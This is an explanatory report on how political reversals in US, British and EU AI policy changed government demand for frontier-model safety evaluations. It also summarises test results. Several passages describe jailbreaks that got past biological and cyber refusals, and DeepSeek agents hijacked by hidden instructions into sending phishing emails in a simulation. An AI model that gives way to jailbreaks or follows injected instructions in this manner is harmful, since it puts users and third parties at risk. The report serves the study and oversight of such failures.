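# Political reversals in AI policy and the safety research that depended on them

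## Evaluation work and how governments came to ask for it

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an artificial intelligence model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Companies run these tests before releasing a model, and since 2023 governments have wanted the results too. The United States, Britain and the European Union gave researchers reasons to build evaluations through an executive order, new public institutes, agreements with companies, and laws. From late 2024, politicians cancelled, redirected or delayed many of those measures, and some later returned in another form. Researchers who had designed their work for a public authority then had to find out whether anyone else wanted it.

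### What an evaluation measures

Most of this work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies and governments base some highly consequential release decisions partly on evaluations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI risk.

A test of hacking skill shows how a capability evaluation works. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full control. The government testers estimate that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. They gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the American company Anthropic announced in April 2026, access to the network and told it to attack. The model finished all 32 steps in three of ten attempts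 and averaged 22 steps; the next best model averaged 16. The network had no active defenders, and nothing penalised the model for actions that would set off an alarm on a real network. The result therefore shows only that the model can take over a small, badly defended network once inside. The UK AI Security Institute later reported that a newer version of the same model finished in six of ten attempts, so a score applies only to the version tested and the time of the test.

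A safeguard evaluation measures whether a model withholds dangerous help that it could give. For *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), 15 specialists wrote 542 questions about biology. A model should refuse 398 of them when a member of the public asks, and answer the other 144, which are harmless even where they touch on risky subjects. The researchers put every question to 52 models ten times, and a jury of three smaller models judged whether each reply contained the substance of what the question asked for. Correct refusals ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the dangerous questions, so the test also needs the harmless ones. Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% of those. Refusal rates don't measure how much the forbidden answers would help an attacker, since the jury did not check them for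 accuracy.

The BioTIER questions are also plain requests, whereas a real attacker might disguise theirs. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* lists resistance to such tricks among its planned additions. Testers already look for these tricks through red-teaming, in which they try to make a system fail or misbehave and change their approach as they go. In testing for the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, an expert got past the biological safeguards of one leading system in ten minutes with a publicly known trick. A system released six months later took more than seven hours and a new attack. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one proves much less, because the outcome depends on who attacks, for how long and with what tools. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) traces red-teaming to cybersecurity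 and finds that it still lacks a coherent theory.

Most frontier developers now run biosecurity tests, as Marshall and colleagues note. The British institute examined more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years. University researchers build tests too, including Pedro Medeiros of the Federal University of ABC in Brazil, who is also on the BioTIER team. Non-profits such as SecureBio, where the BioTIER team is based, sometimes test a model before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes one such test from 2026 and shows how much the results depend on the testers' access. OpenAI switched off its content filters for the testers and also lent them a version of the model without trained refusals. That version set a record on a task about evading the screening of DNA orders. The normal version refused the task, so testers with access only to that version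 would have learnt nothing about the capability.

Outsiders get this kind of access by private arrangement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) describes bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and under which the developer can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. A government has more leverage than a non-profit, which is one reason evaluators cared so much about having governments as users.

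### How governments became users

Governments came to ask for evaluation work within about a year and a half. In the United States, companies first made voluntary safety commitments to the White House; 16 had done so by August 2024, according to FedScoop. President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI in October 2023, and a US AI Safety Institute followed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency that does not regulate. Britain opened its own AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in November 2023. The institute's *Fourth progress report* records that by May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers and had released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. Marshall and colleagues later ran BioTIER on Inspect.

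At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers from several countries promised to publish safety frameworks, their own rules for assessing and managing severe risks from their models. The EU's AI Act entered into force the same year. In November the US institute gained users elsewhere in the federal government through a new taskforce on national security testing, described in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Members from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health were to develop tests and run risk assessments together. By then, a researcher with a good test of a model's skill with pathogens could reasonably expect an official to want it. The public saw less of the results, since the British institute had shared its findings mainly within government and with AI companies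 before its first Frontier AI Trends Report, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

### Five forms of regulatory demand

Regulatory demand is demand for research or testing that exists because a public authority requires, buys or requests the work, or because people expect it to. It takes five forms, which differ in who has to act and what happens if they don't.

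A law can require developers to test their models, as the EU's AI Act does for the most capable general-purpose ones. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 spells out this duty as evaluations, risk assessment, security measures and incident reports. More than two dozen companies had signed the code by December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Developers may write the required tests themselves, so outside researchers benefit only if a developer or the regulator chooses theirs.

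Requiring developers to hire outside auditors helps independent evaluators more directly. The auditor checks whether a developer follows the law or its own safety commitments, and evaluations are part of the evidence. California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) of 2024 included this requirement, but the governor vetoed the bill. The idea has since returned in state law.

Governments can also buy tests, or AI systems that come with test results. The clearest example is still a proposal by Brundage and colleagues to require audits in public procurement, with especially strong terms in areas such as health and defence. A company would then pay for the audit to win the contract. The British government instead employs its own testers.

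In the fourth form, government is a partner under voluntary agreements. On August 29, 2024, the US institute announced memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic, the first of their kind. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company would give the institute access to its major new models before and after public release. The institute and the companies would jointly study how to evaluate capabilities and risks and how to reduce the risks. The institute also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) points out that the memoranda are not legally binding.

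The agreements nevertheless outlasted the executive order behind them. NIST had presented them as building on Executive Order 14110, which President Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. By May 2026 the institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and had renegotiated both agreements to fit the new administration's directives. It had also added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as partners and completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A spokesperson described the older partnerships as "ongoing" in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But the agreements were voluntary, and the government could reopen their terms about as easily as a company could leave.

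The last form is demand anticipated from a law that has not yet passed. California's SB 1047 was still pending when OpenAI and Anthropic signed their agreements with the US government. Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing* (2024) noted that the state's legislators might vote on the bill that same week. SC Media quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcoming the agreement and saying that it mattered for testing to happen at the national level. Researchers anticipate laws too. Marshall and colleagues offer BioTIER as a reference for "emerging regulation". Brundage and colleagues suggest, without having measured the effect, that developers who expect an independent review may invest in stronger safeguards earlier.

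### Demand, funding and need

Regulatory demand for evaluations is different from funding for them. A foundation can pay a team for three years to write a benchmark, a fixed set of scored tasks, that no official or developer ever runs. Conversely, agreements like those of August 2024 give government testers models to examine, and therefore a use for good tests, but do not by themselves pay outside researchers to write them. After a political reversal, a group may therefore keep its grant but lose the only people who would have acted on its results, or lose its grant while others continue to use its tests.

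Need is different again, because a risk can be serious while nobody asks for a test of it. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gives an economic reason why a market might neglect safety. In Tsoy's model one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, for example travel agencies that want a chatbot. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. Each firm then bargains with it over the access fee, adds safety training of its own, and decides how much to sell. A firm's cost per unit is

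c = a + b / n^β

where n is the effective amount of safety training data behind the firm's chatbot, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the penalty for imperfect training, and β sets how quickly more data helps. When the provider spends more on safety, n rises and costs fall for all the firms. The provider, however, recovers only the part of that gain which it can win back in the fee negotiations. It pays the whole bill for its training and receives a share of the benefit, so it may stop too early.

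In this model, a legal minimum level of safety raises investment, but a very strict minimum cuts profits and might drive the provider out of the market. The argument is purely theoretical, and Tsoy limits it to everyday errors such as unqualified advice, excluding catastrophic risks. It still shows that silence from buyers is poor evidence of safety. Silence from governments is also poor evidence, because withdrawing a demand for a test does not change the risk.

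### Four kinds of reversal

A reversal is a political decision that removes, redirects or delays regulatory demand that already existed or that people widely expected. It can be a revocation, a redirection, a postponement or a veto, and there is reason to expect each to cause a different kind of damage.

Revocation cancels a measure in force, as when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. The loss is sudden and is likely to be greatest for work that follows the measure's wording. A reporting template written for the order immediately loses its use, while a test of hacking skill remains valid. Activities that developed around the measure can survive if they have some independent basis, as the August 2024 agreements did.

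Redirection keeps an institution but changes its priorities, as happened to the US and British institutes in 2025, when both also got new names. Staff and access to models can stay, so the total amount of testing need not fall, but some research topics gain a government user and others lose one. NIST wrote of "safe and trustworthy AI innovation" when it announced the agreements in 2024, but of national security and international competition in its 2026 announcement. Such a shift should help research on cyberattacks or pathogens and hurt research on, say, discrimination. Press releases can exaggerate the change, though. The taskforce of November 2024 already served national security, and CAISI was still convening it in 2026. A list of the tests that staff stopped running would be better evidence.

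Postponement leaves a duty in the law but moves its date, as the EU did with parts of the AI Act. Researchers still have a future user for their work, but the lost time may matter because tests in this field become outdated quickly. When Marshall and colleagues re-ran four models within weeks of the first round, the refusal rates of three had moved by 12 to 28 percentage points. Capability tests also become less useful as models learn to solve them. The UK AI Security Institute found that no model could complete its expert-level hacking exercises before April 2025, and that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them about a year later. A group that finishes a test for a legal deadline and then waits another year may have to rebuild much of it.

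A veto is hard to classify as a reversal. Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of SB 1047 in September 2024 left California law unchanged, so no auditor lost a client under the bill and no developer was freed from an existing duty. One could fairly object that the veto reversed nothing, and that if disappointed hopes count as reversals, every bill that dies in committee is one too.

The objection is right about the law, but research plans depend on expectations. A group that wants an audit method ready on the day a duty begins has to hire people and start building well before then. A failed bill belongs in the category only if people widely expected the demand it would have created, which excludes a bill stuck in committee. SB 1047 qualifies because it had passed both houses of the legislature and needed only the governor's signature.

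Showing that anyone acted on the expectation requires evidence of hires, grants or tests that began because of the bill. The August 2024 agreements do not provide that evidence. Their timing suggests a link, but NIST tied them to the executive order and the White House commitments and did not mention California. Any damage from the veto would have to be found in plans that people dropped or changed, since no budget line or contract will record it. If nobody can identify such a plan, the veto may have done little harm to evaluation research even if it greatly harmed safety.

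## Revocation of the 2023 US executive order on AI

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The order had created much of the federal demand for AI evaluations. How much of that demand ended that day depends on how much of the order agencies had already carried out. They had finished many of its tasks, but the reporting system for companies was only partly built.

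### What the order required

The order compelled model developers only to provide information. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the order's text in the Federal Register, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order used this term for a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or by evading human control. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

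Companies had to report the training they were doing or planning, who held the finished model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs), how they protected the training and the weights, and how the model had performed in red-teaming. NIST was to write guidance for the red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had already run covering biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of models to influence events, and self-replication. These provisions did not require a model to reach a particular score or let officials stop a release.

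The order used computing power as a rough proxy for danger. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single calculations), or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Anyone with a computing cluster that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second also had to report it. A cluster of exactly that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach the model threshold in

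10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days,

and would take longer in practice. The cluster reports could therefore tell officials who was able to train such a model before anyone had started.

The legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president compel companies to supply information about the industries that support national defence. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued in the Federal Register (2024) that makers of military equipment would build AI models into their products, so the government needed to know how developers had tested those models. That reasoning supports surveying developers much better than it supports licensing them. Lawfare later described the Act as an unlikely basis for a president to make the vetting of models mandatory.

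NIST's tasks, due within 270 days, were closer to what evaluation researchers do. Besides the red-teaming guidance, NIST had to help provide test environments, add material on generative AI to two frameworks, and start an initiative on benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities, focusing on areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. The Energy Department had to develop tools for testing whether models could produce nuclear, chemical or biological threats.

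The reporting duty made these tasks more important. NIST cannot make a company follow its guidance, but the red-team results that developers sent to Commerce were to be "based on" that guidance. If NIST adopted a research group's test, the group could have hoped that every developer above the threshold would run it.

### The unfinished reporting rule

On January 26, 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. On September 11, it proposed replacing this one-time survey with a permanent reporting system. A company that planned a training run above 10^26 operations, or a very large cluster, within the next six months would email BIS at the next quarterly reporting date. BIS would send back questions, including some on red-team results, and the company would have 30 days to answer. Once it no longer had such plans, it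 would have to confirm this every quarter for seven more quarters. BIS estimated that responding would take all companies combined about 5,000 hours a year.

The rule gave outside evaluators no part in this process, and the answers would have been confidential. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, proposed a larger role for third-party evaluators and a voluntary reporting channel for company staff and others. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, sent suggestions on red-teaming and security. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) found too little justification for quarterly reports and asked for annual ones. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to the computing thresholds.

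Comments on the proposed rule closed on October 11, 2024, less than four weeks before the presidential election. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, still listed the rule as unfinished in mid-November. BIS seems neither to have issued a final version nor to have formally withdrawn the proposal.

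### The orders of January 20 and 23, 2025

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, in an order that cancelled more than 70 earlier orders and memoranda (Federal Register, 2025). The entry for Executive Order 14110 is one line, well down the list. The order's statement of purpose covers diversity programmes, border policy and climate policy, and does not mention AI.

After the revocation, Commerce had no presidential instruction to demand reports, and NIST and the Energy Department had no tasks or deadlines under the order. Actions agencies had already taken did not lapse automatically. Trump told the directors of two White House policy councils to review every action taken under the cancelled orders and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate. He started a separate review of all national security memoranda from the Biden years. One of these, from October 2024, had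 made the US AI Safety Institute the government's centre for testing advanced models (White House, *Key AI Accomplishments*, 2024).

Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which set the standard for the review of AI measures. The order (Federal Register, 2025) required his advisers on science, AI and national security to examine everything agencies had done under the 2023 order and identify whatever conflicted with, or might obstruct, a policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those measures as far as the law allowed, and grant any available exemptions in the meantime. Officials could keep an evaluation tool or guideline if they thought it helped the new policy or did not obstruct it.

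The order also gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise its memoranda on how federal agencies use and buy AI, and gave the advisers 180 days to write an AI Action Plan.

There was a lot to review, as the Biden White House had counted more than a hundred completed actions by October 2024. National Law Review lists tasks and results by agency, and the Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) also mentions a safety consortium of about 280 members. The table tracks the work most directly related to evaluations.

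| Work under the 2023 order | State by January 2025 | Effect of the January orders |
|---|---|---|
| Company reports on training, weights and red-team results | One mandatory survey; companies had reported | Instruction to collect reports ended at once |
| Quarterly reporting rule | Proposal only | Lost the order behind it; apparently never finished |
| Reports by cloud providers on foreign customers' training runs | Draft rule from January 2024 | Went to review |
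| NIST guidance on generative AI risks and secure software | Published in July 2024 | Voluntary and already in circulation; open to revision |
| NIST guidance on red-teaming and misuse | Published, partly as drafts | Lost its link to compulsory reports |
| Energy Department test tools | In use for tests of nuclear risk | Tools remained; the instruction to develop them ended |
| Testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | In force since August 2024 | Continued, because they rested on the companies' consent |
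| Budget office memoranda on federal use and purchase of AI | In force | Revision due within 60 days |
| Screening of DNA orders by suppliers to federally funded researchers | Framework complete; condition due in 2025 | Went to review |

Work published before the order was revoked was fairly well protected. Commerce released guidance on red-teaming, secure development and the risks of generative AI on July 26, 2024, according to a law firm's note distributed by PublicNow (2024). Developers could keep using those documents after the revocation. But NIST held back a red-teaming report that was still unpublished when the administration changed.

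Commerce also kept its power to demand information, which it held under the Defense Production Act through Executive Order 13603 of 2012. Trump did not revoke that order, so BIS could in principle have sent developers another survey the day after he revoked the 2023 order.

### How much demand disappeared

The number of developers that had reported is not public. The Biden White House wrote only that "these companies" had notified Commerce of their red-team results, training plans and clusters. In September 2024 BIS put the combined number of companies above its model and cluster thresholds at "between zero and 15", a wide range given that it had surveyed the industry in January.

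No known model had crossed the general threshold while the order was in force. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) found none officially reported above 10^26 operations as of July 2024, although an outside estimate put one model above the lower threshold for biology. BIS wrote that the general threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (February 2025) reported no change. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the first model to pass 10^26 was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released that month. The order also covered training in progress, and at least some of Grok-3's training almost certainly took place before January 20, but the reporting duty ended just as models were beginning to reach the threshold.

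The revocation arguably did evaluators very little harm. Companies had answered one survey and were not making quarterly filings. Their reports were confidential, they did not have to hire outside testers, and the government's main access to unreleased models came from voluntary agreements, which remained in place. Developers that were already red-teaming their models for their own reasons could continue.

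The opposing argument depends on how the reporting system would have developed. *Training Compute Thresholds* points out that the thresholds were meant to capture future models. Epoch AI projects around 30 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Commerce could have raised the threshold, and BIS expected such updates to limit the number of companies affected. But under any sensible threshold, the leading developers would have reported red-team results every quarter, and NIST's guidance would have shaped the tests. After the revocation, that guidance, which might have become the common format for compulsory reports, was again only advice.

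Both arguments are sound, but they concern different dates. Very little binding demand existed in January 2025, though a good deal was on its way. It is harder to show that researchers lost work they had begun in anticipation of it. METR's comments on the reporting rule and on the US institute's draft guidance about misuse show that evaluators took the expected rules seriously. But a comment takes only days or weeks to write, and METR had other users for its tests. The expected rules were also never certain to take effect. The Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to repeal the order two months before BIS proposed its rule, so anyone who hired staff because of that rule took the risk that the election would end it.

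Without the reports, the government had to rely on what developers chose to tell it, just as the number of very large models was about to grow quickly.

### Why the order was easy to cancel

A president can issue an executive order, and a successor can revoke it, without a vote by the legislature or any requirement that an agency take comments or give reasons. The January orders also state, as such orders normally do, that they create no right enforceable in court, and an evaluator who had built a test around the 2023 order had no legal claim when it ended.

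A finished regulation would have been harder to remove. To repeal one, an agency normally has to propose the repeal, invite comments and give reasons that can withstand a lawsuit. Executive Order 14179 allowed for this by letting agencies "propose suspending, revising, or rescinding" measures they could not simply drop. The reporting rule would also have cited the Defense Production Act and the 2012 order as authority, so it would not have depended on Biden's order alone. But BIS took more than ten months after the order to propose the rule, and the remaining four months were too few to finish it. A statute would have been even harder to remove, because only Congress could have repealed it.

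### What the Action Plan asked for instead

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, brought back much of the demand for testing but not the compulsory reports. It recommended that the renamed US institute, CAISI, work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, especially those from cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It also called for NIST and CAISI to write guidelines to help federal agencies run their own evaluations, and for the government to invest in testbeds and the science of measuring AI systems. A researcher who had prepared a biosecurity benchmark for the 2023 order could offer it under the new plan with few changes.

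Biden's order had called for "robust technical evaluations" as part of its policy on civil rights. The Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, the main federal guide to managing AI risks. It also recommended a new kind of evaluation, in which CAISI would examine Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party positions. These recommendations were addressed to agencies and did not require American developers to test models or report results.

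Trump went further in June 2026 with an executive order on AI oversight. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) calls it a notable departure from his deregulatory approach. Developers may submit their most capable models for government review for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, according to Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*. An earlier draft reportedly asked for up to 90 days, and the White House pulled it after Trump raised concerns about competition with China.

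Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that officials also had 60 days to set up a classified process for benchmarking models' cyber capabilities and to decide when a model falls under the order. Evaluations are therefore more central than they were in 2023, when computing power alone decided which models the interim rules covered. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* describes the new order as broader than Biden's, although companies can decline to take part. However, researchers without security clearance will struggle to contribute to a classified benchmark, and a later president could revoke this order as easily as Trump revoked Biden's.

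## Renaming and redirection of the US and British AI safety institutes

Revoking the 2023 order did not abolish the US AI Safety Institute, as Meyer (2025) pointed out a month later in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*. Trump's officials kept it, renamed it twice and redirected it to different work. The damage is hard to judge from outside. Researchers can still send tests to the institute, but whether anyone there can use them depends on its topics, its money and staff, and who may see the results.

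### The US institute's tasks before and after June 2025

The Commerce Department announced the institute in November 2023 with three jobs: helping to develop standards for testing models, developing standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and providing test environments where researchers could study new risks and known harms. The institute's strategic vision of May 2024 covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights.

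On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it new tasks, listed in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). CAISI was to sign voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security. It was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Much of the rest of the list concerned foreign competitors.

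| Subject | AI Safety Institute, 2023–24 | CAISI, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking, biological and chemical threats | Part of a wider range of risks | Main focus of evaluations |
| Foreign models | Not among the announced tasks | Capabilities, adoption, backdoors and foreign influence |
| Authenticating AI-generated content | Standards to develop | Not listed |
| Individual rights, which take in fairness | Among the risks to address | Not listed |
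| Access to developers' models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
| Work abroad | Building a network of similar institutes | Guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation; US dominance of standards |

Lutnick's announcement left out fairness and content authentication, but did not say that work on them would stop. He complained that earlier officials had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". NIST had already cut similar subjects from the research agreement that the institute's outside partners sign.

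The institute's testing changed less than the list did. In late 2024, the institute and its British counterpart published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The tests covered biology, hacking and software development, all of which fall within the 2025 list. Neither set of tests checked for fairness. The change therefore mainly hurt people who wanted federal standards for labelling synthetic images or hoped the institute would eventually test for discrimination.

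Federal policy also continued to include some research usually called "safety". The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing for a congressional hearing, notes that the Action Plan of July 2025 advised CAISI and two research funders to prioritise interpretability (understanding how AI systems work) and control (keeping them under human control). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as aligning systems with human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from cyberattacks. That distinction fits CAISI's work only loosely, because a test of whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon is about the harm the model could do, whether officials call it safety or security.

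### Money, staff and directors

The US institute nearly lost most of its staff before it was renamed. In February 2025, Meyer writes, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The cuts targeted workers on probation, which typically lasts a year, and the institute was barely a year old, so most of its staff were still on probation. In early March NIST dismissed only 73 people, according to press reports at the time. Many others accepted the government's offers to resign or retire early that year, so the dismissals alone understate the loss. The institute survived and continued testing models.

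The US institute's budget hardly changed after the renaming. It had been poorly funded from the start under President Biden, whose request for nearly $50 million for the 2025 fiscal year Congress did not provide. In November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, put the allocation at $10 million a year, about what Congress had set aside in early 2024. The institute's workload did grow, and by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations. OpenAI, one of the companies whose models it tests, has asked policymakers to give the institute more money.

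Leadership was much less stable than funding. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, announced her departure in February 2025. In April 2026 the administration hired a new director and fired him within days, according to the Associated Press. Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, took over that month and resigned in July. A Commerce official told reporters that everyone had understood his appointment to be interim (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, who already ran NIST, became acting director. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by November.

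A few months without a director may matter more at CAISI than at a regulator with fixed legal duties. CAISI gets access to unreleased models only because companies agree to provide it. Someone has to negotiate that access and defend the institute's role when other agencies want that role, as they did in the summer of 2026.

### What CAISI tested: the DeepSeek evaluations

After its redirection, CAISI used some of its funding to evaluate models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose model weights anyone can download. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the first report, from September 2025, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common jailbreak (a trick for getting around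 a model's refusals), DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

Other tests measured agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while doing a task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow the attacker's instructions than agents built on leading American models. Some of the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails and stole login details in a simulation. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

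Lutnick announced the results by saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". A reader could fairly suspect that CAISI had designed the tests to support that claim. The second evaluation is better evidence of whether CAISI designs tests that way, because CAISI (2026) explained its method in detail and reached some conclusions that did not fit Lutnick's claim.

In April 2026 CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own cloud servers and tested it on nine benchmarks in five areas: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It chose the benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop the ones on which DeepSeek did well. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to rule out a faulty installation. For agentic tasks it used Inspect, software that the British institute had released two years earlier.

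DeepSeek's technical report suggested that V4 was about as capable as the American models released two months before it. CAISI put the lag at about eight months. The two estimates differed mostly because they were based on different tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 scored 90%, close to the 91% of Anthropic's Opus 4.6. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. On a semi-private set of abstract puzzles, the scores were 46% and 63%. A developer may have trained on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so results on hidden ones deserve more weight.

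To combine the benchmarks, CAISI borrowed a method from the analysis of school exams called item response theory. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the model solves the task with probability

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model solves a task half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties from the observed results, then expressed ability on a scale where 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. GPT-5.5's odds of success are therefore about 13 times as high, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

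The eight-month figure depends on how CAISI weighted the tests. Each of the five areas counts equally, so three mathematics benchmarks on which every leading model scores above 90% together count as much as the hacking benchmark, on which GPT-5.5 scored 71% and V4 an estimated 32%. The combined number is therefore an unreliable guide to cyberattack ability alone. Outsiders cannot rerun PortBench because CAISI keeps the tasks secret to stop models from learning them.

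In 2025, CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. In 2026, it found that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. CAISI could have left out the 2026 comparison if it only wanted to please Lutnick. Political priorities clearly influenced what CAISI tested, especially its check for Communist Party narratives, but the published numbers give little reason to think that those priorities influenced the results.

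### Executive Order 14409 and the halt in publication

A month after the DeepSeek V4 report, the White House gave the most sensitive part of this work to other agencies. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, put the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge of a classified process for benchmarking models' hacking abilities. These agencies were also to design a voluntary scheme for reviewing models before release.

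The order mentions NIST only as one of several bodies to consult. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", after consulting officials on a list that does not include NIST. The order does not mention CAISI. Lutnick's list had limited CAISI to leading unclassified evaluations, so the White House had an obvious reason to look elsewhere once it wanted classified ones.

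Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, repeated his support for having the NSA lead such evaluations, according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). The NSA has expertise in hacking that a standards agency can't match. The case for CISA and the Treasury is weaker. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and proposed cutting a further $700 million from its budget, and that the Treasury knows about threats to banks but lacks the expertise to lead on AI risks in general. The order came with no new money and, according to the Congressional Research Service, left the resources and roles for the benchmarking process unclear.

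One week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the Journal's story. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials behind the instruction. The Journal linked it to fears that people could misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI could still test models internally and work with other agencies. Some officials thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

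CAISI did publish at least one more report. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated July 8 and cites a company valuation from July 17, so it came out more than a month after the reported instruction. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June, to be about as capable overall as an American model released six months earlier, and about as capable at hacking as one released four months earlier. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but it never refused when CAISI asked it to develop working attacks on a browser engine without stating a malicious purpose.

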